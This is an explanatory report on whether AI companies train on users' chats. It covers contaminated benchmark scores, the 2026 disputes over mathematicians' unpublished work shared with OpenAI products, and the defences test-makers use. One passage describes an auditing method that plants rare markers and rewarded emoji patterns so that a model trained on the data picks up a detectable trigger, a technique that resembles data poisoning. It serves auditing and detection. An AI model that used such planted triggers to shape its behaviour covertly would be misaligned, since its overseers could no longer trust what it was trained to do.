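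Within months of ChatGPT's release, researchers suspected that its users were contaminating it with test material. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023), Aiyappa, An and colleagues looked at stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. Another group had tested ChatGPT on two collections of tweets and published the results on December 30, 2022. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT several times. If OpenAI was training it on users' conversations, the new versions might have learned from the tweets the group had pasted in.

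Aiyappa and colleagues tested the January 30, 2023 version of ChatGPT on 860 tweets from the SemEval collection, mostly following the earlier group's procedure. On a 100-point scale, its average score was 12.5 points higher than in the original results on one measure and about 8.6 points higher on another. The February 13 version gained only 6.1 and 1.9 points over the original results. On the second collection, P-Stance, which they could use only with the February version, the gains were 0.7 and 0.3 points.

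OpenAI may simply have improved the model. Aiyappa and colleagues thought this was not obvious, because the updates were mainly meant to make ChatGPT more restrained, and some users found it less impressive afterwards. The tweets had also been online for years, so the original version could already have been trained on them.

The procedure also differed between versions. In January, the researchers entered many tweets into the same chat by hand, which let earlier tweets influence later answers. In February, a program opened a new chat for each tweet. They couldn't repeat the questions to measure random variation, and they had to infer which version the earlier group had used.

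The P-Stance result counts somewhat against contamination, since the earlier group had pasted those tweets too, but OpenAI could have selected conversations from one collection and not the other. Aiyappa and colleagues concluded that their results could neither prove nor disprove a leak. The chemist's thirty additional correct answers are similarly inconclusive, although she can rule out the web as a source if she never published her questions.

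### Tracing a text to a chat

Even a convincing positive result shows only that the model trained on the text, not that the text came from a chat. Liu and colleagues tried to trace their book passages by elimination. They searched two large collections of web text for the passages over 150 words and found no exact match for about 90% of them. When they ignored differences in punctuation and capitalization, only about 13% had no match. Since 80 of the 81 books were in known pirate libraries, they inferred that the models had probably trained on whole books. This inference is reasonable but circumstantial, and nobody can do the same for chats, because the companies' logs aren't public.

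A better approach is to create texts that can reach the company only through a chat. Researchers could invent 600 facts, each pairing a made-up object with one of four values chosen at random. They would paste 200 into accounts with training on and another 200 into accounts with training off, and keep the last 200 to themselves. They would not publish any of the facts. They would also not rate any replies, because a rating can override an opt-out, as *Position* (2025) notes. When new models came out, they would ask them about all 600 facts from new accounts, with memory and web search turned off.

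A model that had learned none of the facts would get about 50 right in each group, and chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than 17 correct answers between two groups. If the model got 80 right from the accounts with training on and about 50 from each of the other groups, the chats would be the only plausible source. If it also did well on facts from the accounts with training off, the company would need to explain how the model had learned them.

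The random values matter because models make plausible guesses. In *Do LLMs Retain or “Leak” Retrieved Knowledge* (2026), Bhan, who runs a marketing software company, describes asking chatbots for the name of his pet octopus. One answered "Otto", the name of one of the company's products. The guess was wrong, but it could have been right if he had chosen a more predictable name.

Nobody appears to have published a full run of this experiment on a live chatbot. In a similar study, Bhan gave six chatbots the answers to 30 questions about private facts, then asked the questions again, and none of the chatbots answered correctly. But he tested the existing products instead of waiting for later models, and he didn't compare accounts with training on and off. The study shows that the facts didn't carry over from one exchange to the next, which has little bearing on whether conversations are used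 for training.

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) came closer, but in a simulation. It describes a way to catch a company that trains on users' documents after promising not to. An auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and asks the chatbot to include an unusual pattern, such as a sequence of emojis, whenever the marker appears. The auditor then gives those replies good ratings. If the company uses the documents in reinforcement learning, the next model should be slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker appears, even if it can't recite anything from them.

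The researchers trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half of them with the documents. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they detected 67% of the models trained with the documents for one task and 60% for the other. At the 67% detection rate, about 87% of alarms would be correct if half of all companies broke their promise, but only 43% would be if one in ten did. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, a share that an outside auditor would find difficult to achieve. In a set of 31,000 examples, the auditor would need 310, which would take about 310,000 conversations if the company selected one in a thousand.

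### Why finding nothing would prove little

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with the 600 facts and the new model got about 50 right in every group. The company might never have selected their chats for training. If it selected one chat in a thousand, the researchers would need about 3,000 chats for a 95% chance that it selected at least one. At the lower rate estimated earlier for ChatGPT's post-training, they would need about 100,000.

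The controlled training experiments suggest that one copy of each fact may also be too few. If one pasted copy in a thousand reached training, the researchers would have to paste each of the 200 facts 10,000 times to get ten copies of it into training, or two million pastes in all. The company might well mistake this for an attack and block the accounts. If the chats were too similar, it might remove most of them as duplicates. The facts also could not include names, telephone numbers or anything else that de-identification might remove.

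A model may still not learn the fact from a selected chat if the company trains it only on the chatbot's replies, because it can copy the fact from the user's message instead of storing it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) advises auditors to test copying separately from recall by hiding or replacing the secret while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. It also recommends reporting the spacing between repetitions and the delay between the repetitions and the test, because both can substantially change the result.

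Timing is also a problem outside the laboratory. A model released in October may have finished training on chats in June, so it could not have learned facts that researchers pasted into chats in August. The researchers could test later models, but each new release would be another point at which the company's filters or further training could remove the evidence.

The company could answer the question much more directly by searching its stored training data for the facts. Some mathematicians have requested this kind of audit for their unpublished work. It would find exact copies even if the model had learned nothing from them, but it could miss a paraphrase.

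## Disputes over unpublished research shared with chatbots

Nobody appears to have run the planted-fact experiment on a live chatbot, but something like an accidental version of it occurred in 2026, when OpenAI announced results closely related to unpublished work that two groups of mathematicians had shared with its products. The dispute is about where the ideas came from, and does not depend on whether the results are correct.

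The researchers hadn't withheld a comparable set of ideas from chatbots as a control, so training is only one of several possible explanations for why their work resembled the company's.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which mathematicians regard as a step towards the full problem.

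Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with him in a private capacity, spent almost a year on problems of this kind. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they made heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had their breakthrough on August 15, a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force.

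Buckmaster says that they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. In his public statement, he did not mention his training setting or whether his account was personal or business. Either could determine whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the drafts, because they exclude data from users who have opted out and, by default, from business customers.

OpenAI gave its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a post with the same title as Willison's. On September 1, its staff heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. The model ran as many agents, which could run code, exchange messages within groups and read a stored copy of the internet.

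OpenAI staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem. Two versions ask for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and two ask for a proof that they can blow up. Staff also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and OpenAI spent another 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed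 by credit controversy* that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results on September 7, and OpenAI announced its own the next day.

| Equations | Viscosity | Outside force | Who proved that they can blow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | None | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Euler | None | None | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth | OpenAI |

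Buckmaster added that he and Alpöge believed they also had a blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but hadn't finished checking it.

When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, he took it as a warning sign, because he knew of almost nobody else attacking the problem that way. But both official versions of the problem that ask for a blowup allow a force, and OpenAI had assigned agents to each, which accounts for the choice of problem. Scientific American credits the approach in OpenAI's proof to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on forced blowups for several years. Buckmaster also credits them with the ideas behind his own results.

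Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that now that the company could see the pair's work, the two approaches "appear to be different". OpenAI's post gives the example of the Euler results, only one of which includes a force. This is weak evidence that the approaches to Navier–Stokes differ, because OpenAI's proof there does use a smooth force.

### What OpenAI said about the drafts

Before the announcements, Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether their model had trained on his Codex sessions or could access them. They told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

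OpenAI wrote in its September 8 post that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that, although this was unlikely, it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Both statements can be true, because an agent may be unable to open a user's chats but still run on a model trained on data from them.

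The blog post *your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and said that every company with a language model does the same. His statement is more definite than OpenAI's terms, which say only that the company "may" do this, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used any particular person's sessions. The post concludes that there is no public proof of wrongdoing with the data. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

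The next day, OpenAI told the New York Times "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training". This denial is compatible with the earlier caveat because it covered only Buckmaster's use of Codex since about July 9, while the caveat covered everything that both mathematicians had ever done with OpenAI's products.

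That period includes the most important part of the project. The breakthrough came on August 15, and Buckmaster describes progress before the last month as slow. If the denial is right, the model learned nothing from his Codex drafts of the forced Euler proof. The denial does not cover his earlier sessions, anything Alpöge typed, or conversations in ChatGPT. The quoted statement gives no reason for the two-month limit. The reason may be that the newest user data in the model's training set dates from before July. OpenAI could make the denial much more convincing by publishing the date of that data.

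The two sides also disagree about when they made contact. OpenAI wrote that it approached the pair after it had finished the project and its Lean check on September 6. Buckmaster says he emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3 to say that the rumor was probably about him and Alpöge, and that OpenAI asked the next day for a meeting. His email contained no mathematics and did not name an equation, but a reader could have guessed the field from Buckmaster's name.

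The order of events matters because OpenAI moved its agents onto Navier–Stokes around this time. If the Euler agents started on September 1, when the first agents did, and ran for 50 hours, they can't have finished before September 3. OpenAI says it made the move because the Euler agents succeeded, which would be reason enough. Dated prompts would show whether the email influenced the decision.

Much of the public quarrel was about credit. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pushed to leave Alpöge off a proposed paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck denied trying to deprive anyone of credit for their own work and apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Whether OpenAI behaved badly in those talks is a separate question from whether it trained on the drafts.

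### Non-sofic groups

The second mathematician to come forward was Andreas Thom of TU Dresden. The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn't use their work* brought his case to a wide audience. Thom works on group theory. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one operation after another always gives another operation in the collection. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate every finite part of it as closely as desired.

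More exactly, for any finite subset F of the group and any error ε greater than zero, it must be possible to assign each element of F a permutation of the same n objects, for some number n. The permutations must combine as the elements do, except on at most a share ε of the objects, and the permutations for different elements must disagree on almost all the objects. For about 27 years, nobody knew whether any group lacked this property.

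On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had constructed one, as part of a set of ten solved problems, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). The company acknowledged that the result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun, according to a report in The Verge summarized by InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026).

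Thom and a colleague in Dresden had used ChatGPT in the preceding months to discuss extensions of that work. One topic was the expander matching problem, which concerns how to pair up points in sparse but very well-connected networks. Thom turned off the use of his conversations for training on June 29, a month before the announcement, but this gave him no assurance about his earlier conversations.

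The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes his emails and posts most fully, though the blog is careless in places (it gets Alpöge's first name wrong). Shortly after the announcement, Thom wrote to Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether the conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke replied: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

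News outlets described this reply differently. In a sensational Chinese article, *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026), 新智元 presented it as OpenAI's flat denial of plagiarism. 新智元 also wrote that Thom had typed large amounts of core derivations and proof details into ChatGPT, which goes beyond the topics he listed in his email. Notebookcheck described the email as a one-line reply from Sellke and noted that OpenAI had not publicly responded to Thom's posts. A researcher's private email is weaker evidence than a company statement, since it may reflect only what that researcher knew.

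Sellke's answer, "that did not happen", reads as a denial of both training and direct access. Thom thinks it can only have addressed direct access, because OpenAI later admitted, in the Navier–Stokes case, that it couldn't rule out a contribution from users' de-identified data. He called the answer "plainly dishonest" in hindsight, which is harsher than the evidence supports. The cases involved different models and dates, and Sellke may have had grounds for a firm answer about Astra. But he didn't give any, and Thom's complaint that nobody outside OpenAI can check the answer is fair.

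Thom also argued that de-identification offers researchers little protection, because it can remove a name from a conversation but "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". He objected that researchers' unpublished work could, without their consent or any credit, improve a model that then competes with them to publish first.

Thom's mathematical reason for suspicion is that he and Kun had not been pursuing the most popular route. Other approaches, particularly through quantum games, looked more promising, so he wondered how the model had found theirs and used their techniques in such detail. The model could have learned the route from their papers if they had published it, and a system that can try many approaches quickly has less reason than a person to favor the popular one. Thom's case would be much stronger if the proof used a step that appears in his chats but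 in none of his papers with Kun. He has not claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his chats.

### Where the ideas could have come from

Training can explain either case only if OpenAI selected at least one of the conversations and the model learned something useful from it. Suppose Buckmaster and Alpöge held 2,000 Codex sessions with training allowed. If OpenAI selected each session with probability 0.00003, the chance that it trained on at least one would be 6%, and with probability 0.001 it would be 86%. So it would not be surprising if some of their drafts had reached a training set.

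It is much less clear that a model would learn a method from such drafts. The controlled experiments tested recall of sentences and answers, and barely tested whether models learn ideas. A model is more likely to learn from an argument redrafted over a year than from one pasted once. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved a blowup for the Euler equations without a force, or for the full Navier–Stokes equations, so OpenAI's model can't have copied either proof from their drafts and at most picked up an approach.

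Willison suspects that the rumor mostly explains what happened. He compares the episode with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has pointed out that a rumor of a bug is now enough for someone to find it, because anyone can set agents to look. A rumor can also make an expensive search seem worth funding. If a company values a famous proof at $100 million and an attempt costs $10 million, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. News that somebody else has succeeded could raise the company's estimate of that chance from 2% to 30% without revealing anything about the method.

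The rumor, a prediction that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes, drew 3.4 million views over a weekend. Every specific claim in it was wrong, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*. The result wasn't Anthropic's and wasn't about Navier–Stokes. Such a rumor can explain why OpenAI started when it did and why it tried all the open Millennium problems, but not why its agents chose a particular method. Buckmaster says that Alpöge had also received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. If that person also described the approach, OpenAI could have learned it without training on the pair's work. OpenAI's denial that it "saw" that work does not clearly exclude a verbal hint.

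In both cases, the simplest explanation is that the methods came from published work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published on forced blowups, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Thom and Kun had published their approach to non-sofic groups, and OpenAI credited it. Private chats could still have contributed, but the published work leaves less for them to explain.

Human steering is harder to assess, because companies have a reason to play it down when they advertise what their models can do. Buckmaster says that OpenAI staff first told him they had only given the model the problem statement. During the same call, he learned that a team had worked on it, had started with easier problems and had used Codex to write the prompt they showed him. OpenAI's post later described most of this. Its staff chose the problems, moved the agents and decided which findings to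 pass on. Each decision gave them a chance to use what they knew or had heard about other people's research, even if the model had learned nothing from users.

Independent discovery happens often enough to take seriously. Scientific American describes two groups that submitted papers on the same quantum cryptography result on the same day. Both credited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. They had put similar questions to the same model, so neither had to see the other's chats. Something similar may have happened with Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude as well as Codex, where they worked mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal model is related to GPT-5.6 Sol and probably shares much of its training data, so the two models might well suggest the same approach.

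Coincidences will also become more common as companies announce more results. On October 6, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. If researchers were privately discussing 5% of those problems with ChatGPT, about 19 results would overlap with somebody's chats even if OpenAI had trained on none of those chats.

For Navier–Stokes, the rumor, the published papers and a search costing millions of dollars are enough to explain what is publicly known, although training on the pair's older sessions could also have helped. Thom's case has no known rumor, so it depends more on how far the proof goes beyond his published work.

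### Records that could settle the disputes

Thom argues that OpenAI should disclose the basis for any categorical denial because it holds most of the relevant evidence. The CyberSec Guru says this would involve his account settings over the period, the datasets behind each version of the model, a working definition of "de-identified data", and a check of the logs from the runs that produced the proof.

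| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The account's plan, training setting and ratings, with dates | Whether the company's terms allowed it to train on the conversations |
| The training data, searched for the researchers' text | Whether the company selected the conversations |
| The date of the newest user data in training | Whether late drafts could have reached the model at all |
| Dated prompts and messages between agents | Whether staff supplied an approach, and when |
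| A comparison of the proof with published papers and private drafts | Whether it shares anything with the drafts that the papers lack |

An auditor would have to search the training data for the mathematics, because de-identification may have removed the names. A match would show that the company trained on the draft, but not that the draft helped the model find the proof. To show that, the company would have to retrain the model without the draft and repeat the search for a proof, probably several times, since a single failure could be bad luck. Each attempt would cost millions of dollars, so no company is likely to do this. Finding no match would be more informative, provided that the auditor also searched for paraphrases and any machine-written text based on the chats.

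Mathematicians can do the comparison with published papers themselves. *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?* (Dehaye, 2026) describes such a comparison for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November. Researchers examined 58 steps of the proof and found an earlier documented technique behind every one. For 48 of them, the whole inference was already present in an earlier argument. If a similar study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof found a published source for every step, the proof could be explained without the private drafts. That would be much harder if a distinctive step appeared only in the drafts.

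OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts and, later, the proof. The prompts could help settle the question of steering, but they contain no information about training. OpenAI does not appear to have published an audit of the disputed conversations or introduced a control designed for unpublished research.

### How mathematicians responded

On September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint declaration on AI. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, invited others to sign. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. The signatories mainly object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks for their models, which they believe harms a field whose real aim is understanding. Excluding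 all users' chats from training would not address that objection.

Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, explained the haste in an interview with 中国新闻周刊, *数学在被毁灭？* (2026). He said that most of his colleagues had not expected events to move so fast and that they now needed rules for the future. Two friends had told him that mathematicians complaining about AI proofs were like ditch diggers complaining about excavators. He preferred a comparison with an archaeological site, where an excavator is faster but may destroy objects that slower workers would have preserved.

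On September 30, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a statement on Mastodon about laboratories that test advanced problems on models other scientists can't use: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". When OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later, the Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), accused the company of ignoring the same request from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, from which OpenAI had claimed legitimacy.

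András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, disagreed with the prevailing view. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argued that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He wants more public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI systems discover it. On this view, a company does no harm by solving a problem first, though a researcher whose private drafts contributed to the solution would still have a claim to credit.

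Some researchers have looked for ways to protect their priority. theHigherGeometer shared an account of a mathematician who had used AI to find a proof in metric geometry and was losing sleep over the time it took to check and rewrite the proof, in case someone else asked an AI the same question. A friend suggested posting a hash, a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can recompute the code and confirm that the file existed when the author posted the code, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. A hash can prove that a draft is older than a company's result, but not that the company used the draft, and it doesn't keep the draft out of training.

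Dehaye, a former number theorist who founded a Swiss association for data rights, recommends combining legal requests for personal data with technical audits and joint analysis of the answers. He has used this approach to help Uber drivers work out how the company's algorithms set their pay. European law gives people a right to ask what personal data a company holds on them, so a mathematician in Germany such as Thom could request his stored chats and account settings. The request might miss the copies he cares about most, because OpenAI may be unable to find a conversation by his name after de-identifying it and separating it from his account.

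## What leaked questions do to test scores, and how test-makers respond

Suppose a company trains a new model on 100 of a test's 500 questions, and this raises the model's accuracy on those 100 by 6.33 points, the average effect in Singh's LeakScale experiment. The model's score on the whole test rises by about 1.3 points (0.2 × 6.33). At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 500 questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points, so drawing a different 500 questions would typically move the score by more than the leak did.

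A rise of 1.3 points can still matter. A longer test has less sampling error, but a leak adds just as much to the score if the same share of questions is exposed. With 5,000 questions, a fifth of them exposed, the sampling error is only 0.7 points and the leak still adds 1.3. Part of the sampling error also cancels out when two models answer the same questions, so a small leak can decide which of two close rivals comes first. It can also raise a score past a threshold. The grand prize in the ARC Prize, a competition to solve visual puzzles, requires a score of 85% on a private test (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A leak of this size would raise a score of 84% to 85.3%, which is enough to win.

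Leaked questions distort rankings most when they reach only one company. If every company trains on the same web page containing the questions, all their models score higher and the order may hardly change. Conversations with ChatGPT go to OpenAI, not its competitors, so a leak through chats is more likely to benefit one company alone.

The leak matters much less when two models are 20 points apart, or when a model is already close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so memorizing every answer could add only about four points.

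### Why a secret test can still leak

Many test-makers now keep their questions off the web. This rules out contamination if the test owner can run the model on her own computers, but not if she has to send her questions to the company that runs the model, as she does with most leading models. The organizers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued that if tests are private, "contamination becomes impossible by design", but that is true only in the first case.

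Exams for people leak more slowly than AI benchmarks. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American college admission test. A student who takes the SAT remembers few of the questions and is unlikely to spread them widely. When a hosted model is tested, the request contains the complete question, and the company hosting the model can log it.

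### What the defences assume

The easiest defence is to test through a company's API, since the usual terms exclude API data from training by default. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as trusting the model's owner. The tester cannot check whether the company keeps its promise.

Zero data retention is safer, because a company can't train on text it has deleted, though the tester still has to trust that the company deleted it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the competition, requires a zero data retention agreement from every company whose models it tests, but acknowledges that its questions may still leak to a limited extent over time.

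The requirement conflicted with the 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026, which covers Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model under those terms. ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 on the first two versions of its benchmark, and for the later Fable 5.2 on all three. ARC Prize may have received an exemption from the storage rule.

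A test owner can also count only the first result from each company. Even if the company keeps every question, the model that took the test had finished training before the company received them. This works only if the company hadn't already got the questions from someone else, such as another tester. It also leaves the owner without unseen questions for the company's next model.

Scores can reveal information about a test even if the questions stay secret. A developer who submits fifty slightly different versions of a system and keeps the best will tend to pick one that happens to suit those questions. ARC Prize therefore planned to report results on the private set for its 2025 competition only once, after the contest closed.

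Replacing the questions makes old leaks nearly useless. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. This works if the owner can write good questions faster than companies can collect and train on the old ones, and if people accept that scores on different versions aren't comparable. Models may master a version before a slow leak can affect their scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unstated rules, was 0.51% at its launch in March 2026. By early September it was 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

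Some test-makers generate new questions from templates each time they test a model. A model can't recall the answer to a question written after it was trained, but it can still benefit from training on other questions from the same template.

### Splitting a test

Many test-makers publish part of a test and hold back the rest. ARC Prize also has a middle category. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation sends to commercial APIs, and 120 private ones, which it reserves for the competition. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. If models that used to do better on the public tasks catch up on the semi-private ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, though better models could also close the gap without a leak.

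Splitting her questions would help the chemist more than any of the other easy defences. She could randomly divide the 200 questions into two halves, paste one half into the chatbot and keep the other to herself. When the new model comes out, she would test it on both. Without a leak, the two scores should be about the same, and chance would produce a difference of 14 points or more only about one time in twenty. If the model scored 25 points higher on the pasted half, her chats would be the most likely cause, because she treated the two halves the same in every other way.

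Her test is too short to reveal a small leak, however. She would need almost 1,000 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.33 points. Running the new model on the held-back half also gives those questions to the model's maker, so her next comparison needs new held-back questions or an API with terms she trusts.

### Bringing the model to the test

Reserved questions stay useful longer if they never leave the owner's control. In the ARC Prize competition, entrants submit complete programs, which run without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion weights. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored others at very low precision to fit it onto four modest graphics processors. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

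Faisal reports that the winner solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% the year before. Entrants never saw those tasks, so they can't have leaked them by pasting them into a chatbot. But only models with downloadable weights can take part.

Closed models need a testing method that hides the questions from the company and the weights from the test owner. Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, an open-source platform that supports five ways of running a test. They measured three of these with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on a test of 5,153 items. The times below are calculated from their per-item figures.

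| Where the test runs | Who can see the questions | Who can see the weights | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model maker's API | Test owner and model maker | Model maker | Not measured |
| The test owner's computers, with an open model | Test owner | Anyone | Not measured |
| A trusted third party's computers | Test owner and third party | Model maker and third party | 4.6 minutes |
| Sealed hardware | Test owner | Model maker | 4.6 minutes |
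| Two computers exchanging encrypted data | Test owner | Model maker | 17.6 hours |

With sealed hardware, each side encrypts its files, and a protected processor decrypts them where even the machine's operator can't read them. This slowed the test by only about 1%, but both sides have to trust the hardware. Encrypted computation requires trust only in the mathematics, but the two computers exchanged about 199 terabytes of data, compared with 25.5 gigabytes for the sealed hardware. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture (its design, without the weights), which companies often keep secret, and the fastest versions of the method assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly.

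Sealed hardware looks like the practical choice for a large commercial model. The main obstacle is getting the company to agree to load its weights onto a machine outside its usual systems, since a chemist with 200 test questions has little to offer in return.

### FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Scale's leaderboards

FrontierMath has 338 difficult mathematics problems, of which 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI funded its development. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal.

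This gives OpenAI far more than it could plausibly collect from chats. If it selected one in every thousand questions that users pasted, they would have to paste 250,000 to match the number it received directly, and most of those would lack official solutions.

Access to FrontierMath problems hasn't guaranteed OpenAI the top score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88% for Anthropic's model and about 75% for OpenAI's. GPT-5.5 might have done worse without the access, so its lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its promise. Comparing GPT-5.5's scores on the 50 hidden problems and the 250 visible ones would be a better check. At 75% accuracy, though, the sampling error on 50 problems is about six points, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

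Keeping test questions secret also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't report mistakes in problems they can't see. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark. A faulty answer key could easily distort a score by more than 1.3 points.

Epoch AI avoids leaked answers by keeping a separate collection of unsolved problems. Programs check the solutions that models propose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on these problems offers access to the checkers for a fee, on equal terms and without exclusive deals. Each problem can be used only until it is solved. User chats could still help a company if a mathematician had pasted in a promising partial solution.

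Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, is more exposed. Truong and colleagues cite it among the benchmarks that restrict access to at least some of their content. But *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions from the test were on HuggingFace, where researchers share datasets, along with their answers. Leaking those questions through chats adds little to what any company can already download.

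Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, reveals much less about its SEAL leaderboards. According to Truong and colleagues, it describes the broad categories of tasks but keeps the questions and scoring thresholds private. They also say that Scale updates SEAL irregularly and that outside review is planned. Keeping the questions private protects them from web crawlers, but whenever Scale tests a hosted model, it still has to send them to the company hosting it.

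### Gaps between public and private scores

If a company has trained on a test's public questions, its model should do worse on private or newer ones. The comparisons below come from Zeng and colleagues (for 2026), ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (for 2024), and Truong and colleagues (for 2023), who cite earlier work.

| Year | System | Test | Public or older questions | Private or newer questions |
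|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 13.33% | 7.78% |
| 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt's entry | ARC-AGI-1 | 42% | 43% |
| 2024 | icecuber | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 17% |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 14% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 8% | 4.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Codeforces programming problems | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games in ARC-AGI-3 than on the semi-private ones, which is odd because ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them. Training on the public games, or on similar ones, would explain the result. OpenAI wouldn't need user conversations for that, since the public games are free to download.

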